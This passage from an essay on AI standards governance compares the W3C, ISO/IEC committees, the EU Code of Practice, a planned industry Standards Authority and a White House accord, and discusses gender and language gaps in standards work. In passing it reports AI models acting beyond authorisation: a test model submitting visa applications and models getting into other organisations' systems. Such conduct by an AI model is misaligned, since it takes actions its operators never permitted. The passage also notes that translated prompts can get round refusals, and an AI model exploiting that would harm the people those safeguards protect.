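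Few national bodies publish records like these, so there isn't enough evidence to conclude that India is unusually inactive. The same check in Germany or the United States might also find many silent members. ISO/IEC tell convenors to check regularly for inactive experts, which suggests that the problem is common. But China has over 100 registered experts, so it could lose 38% of them and still have more than India had on its whole list.

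### What public money has paid for

The other half of the argument is that public funding can bring in people whom the market leaves out. The clearest example is the EU, whose law on standards lets the Commission give grants to organisations that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment. These grants help fund the work of consumer, small-business and trade union groups at JTC 21, which includes convening one of its working groups. A grant can pay someone to read drafts for years. The W3C has nothing on this scale; its sponsored fund helps people attend a conference.

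The grants have not given their recipients votes, and civil society still seems to supply few of the committee's members. But a convenor may have more influence than a small country that votes at the end. Organisations with a few staff probably benefit more from funding for drafting time than from a vote.

Two of the groups with EU support, the European Trade Union Confederation and Small Business Standards, also have a formal partnership with SC 42 called category A liaison, which ISO lists for 26 organisations. These organisations can appoint experts to working groups and propose new standards, but they can't vote. Consumers International, a worldwide federation of consumer groups, has the same rights. So a trade union could in theory propose a standard on AI at work, nominate the project's leader and supply the first draft, just as a country can. The proposal would then need two-thirds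 of the voting countries to agree and five of them to send experts.

Most of the other 25 organisations on that list are industry associations, technical societies or intergovernmental bodies such as UNESCO and the OECD. Companies can therefore be represented through a trade association as well as through their national bodies.

Public money can also strengthen companies. According to the United States Studies Centre, China has offered companies tax credits or subsidies based on how many experts they send or how many proposals they submit. The Centre wants Australia and the United States to make clear that businesses can claim research tax credits for standards work. These measures may help a country get more seats, but they fund companies, which are already the most common kind of participant on committees. In the United States, members of the NIST AI Consortium sign cooperative research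 agreements. Under these agreements, an agency can share staff and equipment but by law can't pay its partners, so a charity that joins has to fund its own experts.

The EU's approach does more for groups without commercial backing, but it helps Europeans first. The European Trade Union Confederation is the only labour organisation among SC 42's 26 partners. A union in Kigali or Quito would have to go through its national standards body, which has a vote but may have nobody in the working group.

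## The view that AI companies write the frontier rules outside open bodies

A third group of critics argues that the comparison with the W3C makes AI rule-making look more open than it is. EFF lost the fight over EME, but as a paying member it could read the drafts, file formal objections and help force a vote of the full membership. These critics say that a few American companies and the US government are now writing the rules for frontier AI in closed forums where outsiders can't object or vote.

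### A standards body planned by three companies

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American organisation that would test the most powerful AI systems before their release. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then worked on the idea in private. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that they were already talking before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to coordinate their testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the plan three days later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

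By late September the body had a tentative name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027. These details come from unnamed sources in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) adds, from later reports, that the body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Its enforcement powers remained undecided.

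The companies' model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. FINRA is a private self-regulatory body, but federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, reviews FINRA's rules and publishes proposed changes for comment. A broker whom FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a court. Public representatives outnumber industry representatives on FINRA's board.

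The Standards Authority, as reported in September, would have no government oversight. Developers could presumably stay out if they disliked its rules, and the public would have no agency to complain to. The founders could still copy the makeup of FINRA's board without any new law, which would be a fairly easy way to answer some of their critics.

Stan reports that the three companies first wanted a body under federal oversight, but a draft executive order to create one failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The administration may since have become more willing to take part. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, writes that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, may permit industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security. An official's permission would still be much weaker oversight than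 the SEC's continuing review of FINRA.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Gomez accepted that AI needs guardrails, but asked who would write them and who could participate. Cohere competes with the three founders, which gives it reasons to resist rules they write but also makes its complaint matter. At the W3C, a small competitor could buy a membership and cast the same single vote as Google, but the founders of the Standards Authority have not yet offered Cohere anything similar.

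### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of AI companies signed a two-page agreement at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) names six signatories: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. It calls the agreement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred term for AI, while *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

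Under the accord, a company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, covering cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats among other dangers.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
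4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved in the other layers.

This covers much of what a frontier safety standard would contain, but it leaves out the hardest part, which is how dangerous a model has to be before the company must hold it back. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so the accord created a second private forum for writing rules. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic belong to both forums.

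Zuckerberg suggested the accord to Trump at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, and then drafted it, according to press reports summarised in Stan's *‘This is a start’* (2026). If so, the head of a company that the accord covers wrote its first draft. Companies often write first drafts at JTC 21 too, but other participants there can contest them. Only the leaders of other companies and the administration seem to have had a chance to ask for changes to the accord. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign.

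Trump published the text on social media, so the public can read the final version of the accord more easily than a draft at JTC 21. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* describes the standards as voluntary. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

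### Deadlines without a common standard

The administration put a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, in charge of following up. Clayton chairs it, with Andrew Ferguson, Scott Kupor and Emil Michael as vice-chairs. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October. The charter gives it until about 12 February 2027 to decide how the government should handle the technology. At the meeting, the task force commissioned a report on AI risk from the President's science advisers, but discussed no new laws or rules.

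Its leaders have nevertheless warned companies that they will not tolerate inadequate fixes or late reports of incidents. Michael is building a system for the labs to tell the government early about hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems. The task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Even if the accord has no penalties, companies may well cooperate with officials who can cause them trouble in other ways.

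On 3 December the task force met the six companies and agreed dates. By the end of the year, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each company will also aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review its compliance. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) notes that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

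An auditor normally checks a company against standards that someone else wrote. Here the auditor will presumably check each company against its own internal standards, which are due a month after the end-of-December deadline for hiring the auditor. Six companies could meet that later deadline with six different sets of standards. If the Standards Authority opens in 2027, the companies will have hired their first auditors before it has certified any. Its founders would then help decide who is qualified to audit them, and each would pay the auditor it picked.

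The audits could still be useful. An outside expert with good access could find serious problems, and a board will find it hard to ignore a written report of them. But the auditors report to the company's board, so unless the company chooses to publish its audit, outsiders won't know what the auditor tested or whether the tests were strict enough.

### Government testing under unpublished terms

Some frontier rules come from agreements between developers and the government. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) access to major new models before and after their release. Government testers and the developer decide together what to look for. A developer that expects a particular test will prepare for it, even if nobody calls the test a standard.

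In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that in practice the government has ended up with a licensing system. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

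There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A detailed test of whether a model helps with biological weapons could itself help someone build one, and a developer who knew the questions could train a model to pass. Those reasons apply to the test questions, but not obviously to who takes part, how the government decides that a result is acceptable, or what a developer can do if it disagrees. If Lawfare is right that the framework works like a licence, it has real force, yet outsiders have less access to it than they had to EME, which any browser maker could ignore.

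### The argument over a yardstick

On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that the labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise those limits over time. A lab would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring ability by perplexity.

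Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A tester runs the model over a passage and records the probability it gave to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next. With N tokens and a probability p_i for the i-th one,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p_i)

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in ten would score 10, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Because lower scores are better, a lab that set a limit on capability would promise not to go below a certain score without further safeguards. The score also depends on the text, since a model can be excellent at predicting computer code and mediocre at predicting poetry. Whoever picks the text therefore partly decides where the limit falls.

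Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A perplexity floor would also push labs towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. Such training can make a model much better at breaking into computers, for example, without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A lab could therefore stay above the floor while its models became more dangerous.

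W3C working groups regularly have disputes like this one, about what a standard should measure. In one respect it was more open than the debate over the EME covenant, since both companies argued in public while the W3C kept its members' discussions confidential. Any researcher can read the two positions and publish a third. But the labs would set the limits by agreement among themselves, and a lab doesn't have to answer a critic who has no model subject to those limits. The W3C's Director, by contrast, had to answer each objection to EME in writing.

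### Why the companies are doing it this way

The companies' case rests partly on expertise. Hassabis argued that a testing body would need substantial funding, mostly from industry, to attract "world-class technical talent" and pay for the computing power that large-scale tests require. Trump made a cruder version of the same point when he told reporters that the models are very complex and hard for an outsider to examine.

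This is a strong argument for making companies pay and for letting their engineers help design the tests, but a weaker one for letting the companies run the body. FINRA also gets its money from the industry it regulates, but the SEC oversees it. CAISI and its British counterpart, both government offices, have tested frontier models, so outsiders can do at least some of this work if developers give them access.

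Speed is another reason. Zuckerberg told reporters the accord was a start and not the only thing the companies would ever do. Recent incidents had made waiting look risky. Mascellino lists four cases in which Anthropic's models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, along with incidents at OpenAI and Meta. The first deadlines fall 93 days after the signing of the accord, far less time than ISO needs to write a standard. However, ISO produces a text that many organisations can share, and the companies have so far promised only to write their own.

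The companies can also point out that there is no federal law to follow. Duball calls the accord a stopgap for legislation that Trump opposes and Congress has failed to agree on. House Speaker Mike Johnson said advances in the technology had made an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord as a path to self-regulation, though with questions still to answer. By contrast, Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

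Some company leaders want a law as well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, and a government power to block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that the regulator would serve the companies it regulates. Rules are therefore being written in closed venues partly because the administration turned down a more public arrangement, and not simply because the labs want to avoid the state.

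Congress has several proposals for one. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three:

| Proposal | What sets it apart |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators would work inside AI companies, and the government could limit how fast capabilities grow |

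All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate dangerous models and block them, without overriding stronger state laws. None had become law by early December. A regulator would probably change who can take part, because American agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before adopting it. A trade union or a foreign charity could then send a comment and read what the companies had sent. But companies can write longer and better-informed comments, so the problem of cost and staffing would remain. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, and by then the companies' own rules might be well established.

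### Bodies with wider doors

Outsiders have some way in, even in the United States. INCITS, the American committee for information technology standards, has a project on frontier AI risk (594202x). INCITS works under the rules of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which require it to admit anyone whom a standard directly and materially affects, consider objections, and offer an appeal. ANSI's traditional test of balance for safety standards is that no single interest should hold more than a third of the seats. Large companies would far exceed that limit if their share at INCITS matched their share in the W3C's groups.

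INCITS charges for membership, and participating takes as much time as in other standards bodies, so open membership may not produce a balanced committee. It does give a university or a consumer group the right to argue with Google over a draft. INCITS also prepares the American position for SC 42, so a text written there could later reach other countries. The main doubt is whether frontier developers would use an INCITS standard if they had already agreed on one among themselves.

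The Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source software projects, has opened another venue, the Appia Foundation, with 13 founding members, compared with the Standards Authority's three companies. But Linux Foundation projects commonly let anyone contribute technical work while reserving board seats for organisations that pay, so the number of founders is weak evidence of who would control its decisions.

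The Frontier Model Forum, by contrast, admits only companies that develop frontier models and meet its safety criteria. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Anyone can use the technical reports it publishes, but a charity or a university can't join and vote on them.

The best counter-evidence is the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which covers the same American companies' models and has a safety chapter that deals with the same dangers as the White House accord. The European Commission invited outsiders to contribute and put independent experts in charge. It also published successive drafts, so people could see which suggestions had been kept. Companies do not have to sign the Code, but the AI Act's duties apply to them either way, and signing gives them a recognised way to show that they comply.

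The model providers' closed workshops with the chairs gave them an advantage, but they still had to persuade a chair who didn't work for them. Zuckerberg apparently had no such obstacle in September. The view that frontier rules are being written in private therefore fits Washington much better than Brussels.

The table below compares the main venues, leaving out the Appia Foundation.

| Venue | Who is inside | Who else may join | What is public | What force it has |
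|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic | Unclear | Mostly press reports | Not yet decided |
| White House accord | Six American companies and the administration | No open procedure | The text and the deadlines | Voluntary |
| CAISI agreements and the US testing framework | The government and developers | Developers only | Little about the framework | Officially voluntary |
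| Exchange over perplexity | OpenAI and Anthropic | Other labs could respond | Both sides' arguments | None so far |
| Frontier Model Forum | Companies it has admitted | Frontier developers that meet its criteria | Technical reports | Voluntary |
| INCITS project on frontier risk | INCITS members | Affected parties that pay the fee | Drafts, at the comment stage | Voluntary |
| EU Code of Practice | Independent chairs and almost 1,000 participants | Anyone who registered in time | Drafts and final text | A voluntary way to comply with binding law |

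### The people in charge

Nobody has published a participation study of these venues, and the American ones are so small that most of their known leaders fit in a few lines. In September 2024 the Commission published the names and countries of the EU Code's chairs and vice-chairs, which allows a rough comparison.

| Group | People | Countries | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company signatories of the White House accord | Pichai, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Brockman, Musk, Huang | All six lead American companies | 0 of 6 |
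| Leaders of the Super Intelligence Force | Clayton, Ferguson, Kupor, Michael | All American officials | 0 of 4 |
| Others named in the perplexity exchange | Altman, Pachocki, Kaplan | All three work for American companies | 0 of 3 |
| Standards Authority | No leader announced | Three American companies | None named |
| Chairs and vice-chairs of the EU Code | 13 independent experts | 10 from Europe, 2 from Canada, 1 from the United States | 5 of 13 |

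The 13 people named in the American venues are all men, while the EU's 13 include five women. If these 26 people were split at random into two groups of 13, all five women would land in the EU's group only about 2% of the time, so the difference is probably not luck. The accord invited companies, and most sent their chief executive, so the list mainly reflects who runs large AI companies. It doesn't show that the White House or the labs preferred men. Even if women made up a tenth of the people eligible for these roles, a list of 13 would include none about a quarter of the time. The Commission, by contrast, could choose its experts one by one and try for a balance.

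The column on countries is more informative because it doesn't depend on who attended: the organisations in the American rows are American whichever executive they send. Three of the accord's six company signatories were born abroad (Pichai in India, Huang in Taiwan and Musk in South Africa), but none of them represents those places. Hassabis, who proposed the testing body, is British and works in London, also for an American company.

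Other governments have noticed that they are missing. A week before the accord, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI, and Altman told the UN Security Council that the world needed national and international standards. OpenAI has asked Washington to lead that effort. The EU Code also fell short on global participation, since none of its chairs or vice-chairs came from Africa, Asia or Latin America.

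## Whether missing groups change what a standard says

Six men signed the White House accord for their companies, but that doesn't show whether women would have signed a different text. To show that a group's absence matters, one has to find something in a standard that the group would probably have changed. People have looked for this mostly in standards for machinery, tools and protective clothing, and mostly in relation to women. There is less evidence about AI, partly because the AI committees publish little about who takes part.

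### Women in AI and related standards work

SC 42 does not seem to publish how many of its experts are women. The European Commission says that JTC 21's unpublished questionnaire of March 2025 asked about gender. SC 27, a sister committee of SC 42 that writes cybersecurity and privacy standards, shows that counting is possible. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2025) reported that SC 27 had carried out a gender study, adopted an action plan and shown its members a poster on the gender balance in each working group, but the report didn't include the figures.

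The nearest available numbers cover standards work in general. The figures for ISO, the IEC and Canada come from a strategy document by the Standards Council of Canada (2024). They date from around 2019 and are incomplete for ISO and the IEC. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency that also works on AI standards, reported the attendance at its 2024 standards assembly. StandICT.eu is a European project that pays experts to work on computing and telecommunications standards.

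| Group | Women |
|---|---|
| ISO participants | 20–25% |
| IEC participants | 14% |
| Canadian committees that follow ISO's work | 25% |
| Canadian committees that follow the IEC's work | 9% |
| Participants in ITU's 2024 standards assembly | 26% (target: 35%) |
| Experts funded by StandICT.eu in 2026 | 30% |

Women held five of the 22 seats that would make up a W3C Council in 2026, or 23%, so the web is not unusual. A committee that recruits from the AI industry as it stands is unlikely to do much better, since the World Economic Forum estimates, in a figure quoted by ITU, that women are 22% of AI professionals worldwide.

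The more electrical engineering a subject involves, the fewer women seem to work on its standards. *SDG 5 and the Gender Gap in Standardization* (Heß, 2020) examined more than 8,000 organisations with experts on German standards committees and found that only 16.7% had at least one woman among their experts. The share was 42% for testing and certification laboratories and 10.8% for electrical engineering firms. These are shares of organisations, so a company with one woman among 50 experts counts the same as a company that sends only women.

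Parkouda and Nonguierma (2025) found that women on the committees that decide how Canada votes on international standards were also significantly less likely than men to chair them.

ITU's *Outcome of survey on promoting gender equality* (2023) describes what 116 respondents from 47 countries think keeps women out. They said that governments nominate fewer women than men as delegates, heads of delegation and committee leaders, and that few women work in the technical fields that delegates come from. Half the respondents were women, about twice women's share of the 2024 assembly, so the survey is better evidence of which barriers people notice than of how common those barriers are.

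Bonde, a participant in SC 42, had a more positive experience, reporting in *Women in ICT Standards* (2023) "no real challenges" over equal representation after several years of work on the ethical and social effects of AI. Bonde considered it more urgent to get technical and non-technical experts working together. This is one person's account, and anyone who had left the committee because of how others treated them would not have been there to give theirs.

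### Measurements taken from one group

The clearest examples of standards that serve women badly involve body size. CEN and CENELEC's *Designing Standards for all* (2026), a training presentation for committee officers, describes a European standard on machinery that people load by hand. The standard recommends an ideal loading height of 75 cm and a maximum of 175 cm. These heights are based on measurements of men in the US army between 1960 and 1980. At the maximum height, most women would have to lift the load above their heads.

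A second standard in the presentation describes how to measure the warmth of clothing on a heated dummy. It allows dummies from 1.55 m to 1.85 m tall, a range that covers most women, but does not specify body shape. Industry prefers a male shape because it makes the results easier to compare with earlier ones. The standard's text is neutral, but laboratories introduce bias when they use it.

*When One Size Does Not Protect All* (Parkouda, 2020) describes a standard that instructs users of a handheld tool to keep a strong grip so that the tool doesn't kick back. The standard doesn't specify how strong the grip must be. Canadian women aged 20 to 39 have an average grip strength of 28.4 kg, compared with 38.7 kg for men of the same age.

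None of this proves that women were absent when the committees made these choices, or that their presence would have led to better ones. A woman on the machinery committee might have accepted the army data because nothing else was available, and a man could have asked for women's measurements. The committee that wrote an ISO standard on the size of operators' cabs in earth-moving machinery used data on both sexes from the United States, Europe and Asia, and Parkouda credits the data rather than the committee's makeup.

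CEN and CENELEC warn their officers that a committee with equal numbers of men and women does not automatically have expertise on gender. ISO found that balanced committees did not always produce standards that worked equally well for both sexes. It also surveyed 356 people about how their committees dealt with gender. Among committees that had not considered it, 79% thought it irrelevant to their sector.

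That last figure suggests that engineers may leave out women's measurements without ever rejecting them, because nobody thinks to ask for them. Someone whom a tool doesn't fit is more likely to ask. But a rule requiring every committee to look for separate data on men and women would prompt even an all-male committee to ask.

### The Canadian study of accidental deaths

Parkouda had found in an earlier study that countries more active in international standards had a smaller share of deaths from accidents. In the 2020 study, Parkouda also tested whether this was true for both sexes.

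It used 2015 data from 99 countries. Parkouda measured each country's involvement by the number of ISO committees in which it participated or observed, and fitted this equation separately for men and women:

ln(accidental deaths) = constant + B₁ ln(GDP per person) + B₂ ln(years of schooling) + B₃ ln(ISO committees)

"Accidental deaths" means the share of all deaths for that sex that were accidental. The equation includes GDP and schooling because rich, educated countries tend to have fewer fatal accidents and can also afford to send more engineers to ISO. B₃ is the link between committee work and accidents that wealth and schooling don't account for.

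| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of deaths due to accidents | 6.3% | 3.2% |
| Coefficient for ISO committees, 2015 | −0.29 | −0.13 |
| Coefficient for ISO committees, 2012 | −0.28 | −0.12 |
| Variation between countries that the model explains, 2015 | 38% | 14% |

The coefficients for men were statistically significant in both years, and those for women were not. Parkouda concluded that standards protect men more than women, and estimated that a 1% increase in committee participation worldwide would have been associated with about 6,700 fewer accidental deaths among men in 2015.

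That estimate is probably too high. It treats −0.29 as a percentage, but the study's results label the coefficient as standardised, so it is measured in standard deviations. The standard error printed beside it, 0.02, seems to belong to the ordinary coefficient. A coefficient at this significance level is usually about three times its standard error, so the ordinary coefficient was probably near −0.06. The estimate would then fall to about 1,400 men.

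The difference between the sexes is also uncertain. Parkouda found a significant result for men and an insignificant one for women, but this doesn't show that the two differ significantly, and Parkouda did not test whether they do. The 2012 figures imply a margin of error of about 0.23 either way for women, so their true coefficient could be anywhere from about −0.35 to +0.11, a range that includes the estimate for men.

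Even a real difference might have little to do with who writes standards, because men and women die in different kinds of accidents. If, for example, falls in old age cause a larger share of women's accidental deaths, and vehicles and machines cause a larger share of men's, technical standards would save more men even if women had written half of them.

The study never counts women on committees, which is its biggest limitation for the question of absence. A country that sent only men to 500 committees would look the same as one that sent equal numbers of men and women. Parkouda acknowledges that a regression can't prove causation, and that nobody had tested whether gender diversity improves technical committees. The study is a reason to check whether standards protect women as well as they protect men, but it can't show that adding women to committees would close the gap.

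### What varies with law and values

Body measurements have a close parallel in AI. Parkouda cites research in which speech recognition software recognized men's speech more accurately than women's, possibly because women's voices were scarce in the training data. Suppose a system gets 95% of men's words right and 85% of women's. With equal numbers of speakers, its average is 90%, so it would meet a standard that required 90% accuracy overall but fail one that required 90% for each sex.

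An ISO and IEC technical report on bias, which Roberts and Ziosi discuss, takes this approach and treats bias as a special case of inaccuracy. This lets engineers in Lagos and London run the same test and get the same result, but they still have to decide which groups to compare. A committee without Indians, for example, might never think of testing for bias between castes, and its test would then be precise but leave out caste.

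Accuracy also leaves out much of what people mean by fairness. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 people who write or use AI standards, and many doubted that standards bodies could address the rest. One said these bodies are used to deciding how to measure a device, while fairness depends on context and on social questions they have rarely dealt with. Others were more hopeful, as long as the standards gave general technical guidance and did not prescribe an ethical position.

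The American four-fifths rule compares the rates at which an employer selects people from different groups, and treats a rate below 80% of the highest one as a possible sign of discrimination. If an employer interviews 50% of male applicants and 38% of female applicants, the ratio is 76% and the rule flags it. The calculation is purely technical, but the 80% threshold came from American practice and reportedly conflicts with British law. A committee of Americans could easily write that number into an international standard without realising that the law elsewhere may differ. The EME working group similarly had nobody to point out that Indian law treated breaking DRM differently.

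Language models make the problem harder because they mostly produce text rather than countable decisions. A model that describes nurses as women and engineers as men may not break any law, since discrimination law covers only some of the harms that Roberts and Ziosi describe. But an employer's software built on that model could repeat the stereotype when it sorts applications. Someone has to judge which descriptions are unacceptable, and people in different countries won't always agree.

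### Safety tests in other languages

Language affects safety tests too. Roberts and Ziosi note that some models carry over patterns from a majority language to other languages, often with unintended results. A developer that tests only in English can therefore miss failures that a Swahili speaker would notice.

Government AI safety institutes have begun to test together whether models' safeguards work across languages. In a joint exercise in 2025, led by Singapore's institute, participants from countries including Japan, France and Kenya gave thousands of translated prompts to two openly available models in ten languages, among them Swahili, Telugu and Farsi. The safeguards worked better in some languages than in others. AI systems graded the answers, but their reliability also varied, so people who spoke the languages had to check the grades.

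This matters even for the most technical dangers. If a model refuses to help with a weapon in English but agrees in another language, anyone with translation software can get round the refusal. Speakers of many languages should therefore be included partly for everyone's security, and not only out of fairness to those speakers. But this argument only supports having them help with testing, which an institute can arrange by hiring them, without giving them a vote on the standard.

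### The case for a small group of experts

Many people who work on dangerous capabilities would keep the drafting group small, for good reasons. A pathogen behaves the same way in every country. Whether a model helps a novice grow one is a factual question, and few people know enough about both biology and AI to design a test that answers it. Publishing the details to invite comment could help an attacker. A larger committee would increase the risk of a leak and add people who can't judge the test.

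Speed is the other reason. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to feel comfortable in standards work, by which time developers may have replaced the models the standard was supposed to cover. Some interviewees had also seen efforts at inclusion slow the work. Many new participants could not attend regularly, so people joined late and reopened questions the group had nearly settled. Others didn't know the procedures and used them wrongly.

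Even a committee trying to be inclusive may narrow its membership under pressure. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) asked JTC 21 to set up a small group of already active experts to finish drafting six of its most delayed texts. In practice, this requirement shuts out anyone still learning how the committee works.

A wide membership may also weaken a rule. If 40 countries have to agree on when a model is too dangerous to release, the easiest way is to replace a number with a phrase such as "appropriate measures". Consensus gives the most reluctant participants a lot of bargaining power. Roberts and Ziosi point out that it is difficult for people with conflicting ethical views to reach consensus. They conclude that bodies like ISO should stick to general procedures for well-understood problems and leave detailed, fast-changing tests to specialist institutes and industry groups.

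These are strong arguments about who should design a test, but they don't show that a small group will be neutral. Many of the relevant experts work at AI companies, which gain from a lenient threshold. Delay can also help. The long argument in JTC 21 over ISO/IEC 42001, for example, exposed problems with a definition of risk that SC 42's experts had never challenged.

### Three ways for governments to cooperate

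*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, a 2024 policy brief, compares three groups of countries that could write standards for frontier AI. It rates each on responsiveness (how fast it can write and revise a standard), legitimacy (whether a broad range of people and countries take part and accept the result) and technical expertise.

| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Suggested task |
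|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting models |

The first group consists of Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, so nobody from Africa or Latin America would take part. Most of the members are allies, and the brief predicts that their safety institutes will agree quickly and draw on their own research. It also predicts resistance from China and the established standards bodies.

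Adding China would bring in the other leading AI power. According to the brief, the two sides might at least agree on what to do after an accident, which could build some trust. But they would probably negotiate in private, and most other countries, companies and campaigners would be left out. The medium rating for legitimacy therefore reflects the power of the two governments more than the number of people represented.

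SC 42 gets a low rating for expertise because its members are general standards organisations, which depend on advice from people in their own countries. The brief warns that companies could dominate that advice, and suggests that safety institutes should supply it instead. An institute could also ask its country's standards body to nominate an institute scientist to a working group. This would improve SC 42's expertise without removing any country's vote, so SC 42 could keep its wide membership and still earn a higher rating. SC 42's slow procedure would be harder to fix.

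The three groups could also work in sequence. The brief suggests that the Seoul countries could write a standard and later submit it to SC 42 to become an international one. That would save time, but countries outside the Seoul group would receive a finished text and a threshold that the largest developers might already be using.

### Measuring a risk and deciding how much to accept

The Seoul countries would probably agree on a threshold more easily, as the brief predicts, but people in other countries would bear the risk too.

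Suppose releasing a model raises the chance of a deadly outbreak next year by one in 10,000. An outbreak might kill 1,000 people in a country with good hospitals and 10,000 in a country of the same size with poor ones. The expected loss is 0.1 deaths in the first country and one death in the second. The two governments could agree on the measurement and still want different thresholds. The second country might be stricter because it has more to lose, or more relaxed because it has few doctors and badly needs the model's medical advice. Biologists can estimate the numbers, but they have no special authority to choose between these positions for the country.

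The case for wider participation is therefore strongest for decisions about acceptable risk. It rests mainly on the principle that people should have a say in the dangers they face, and on examples such as the four-fifths rule, where one country's choice does not fit another's law. Nobody seems to have compared thresholds set by narrow and broad groups, so we don't know whether a broader group would set stricter ones, or whether fewer people would be harmed.

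For the design of tests, the evidence favours a small expert group that must consult other people on a few specific points. In the cases of the machinery standard, the speech recognition software and the multilingual exercise, competent people measured the wrong population or only part of it. A standard could guard against this by requiring developers to report results separately for men and women where sex might matter, test in a range of languages, and explain which groups they left out. Outsiders could check these requirements without seeing any dangerous details.

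More seats at SC 42 would not be enough to give other countries a say over thresholds. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees reported that poorer countries often abstain there because they have too few people following the work. A government also has little reason to vote for or against a threshold if it has never seen a clear explanation of what that threshold would mean for its own hospitals.

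## Whether committee seats or the firms that implement decide the outcome

Committees write standards, but companies build the browsers and train the models. If a company can ignore a standard it dislikes, changing who sits on the committee will achieve little. The best evidence is the history of HTML, the language of web pages. The browser makers lost a vote on HTML's future at a W3C workshop in 2004, but fifteen years later they controlled the standard.

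### How browser makers took control of HTML

The W3C stopped developing HTML in 2000 and set out to replace it with XHTML, a stricter language. Browsers accept untidy HTML, but XHTML required authors to follow rules such as putting quotation marks around every attribute value. The next version, XHTML 2.0, also departed from the way people already wrote web pages.

In June 2004 about 60 people attended a W3C workshop in San Jose on web applications. Two browser makers, Mozilla and Opera, proposed extending HTML step by step so that existing pages would keep working. W3C (2004) recorded two straw polls on versions of this plan, which lost 11 votes to 8 and 14 to 8. A plan to combine newer W3C formats, mainly for mobile phones, won 19 to 0. The polls weren't binding, but the W3C said afterwards that it didn't intend to put resources into the browser makers' plan.

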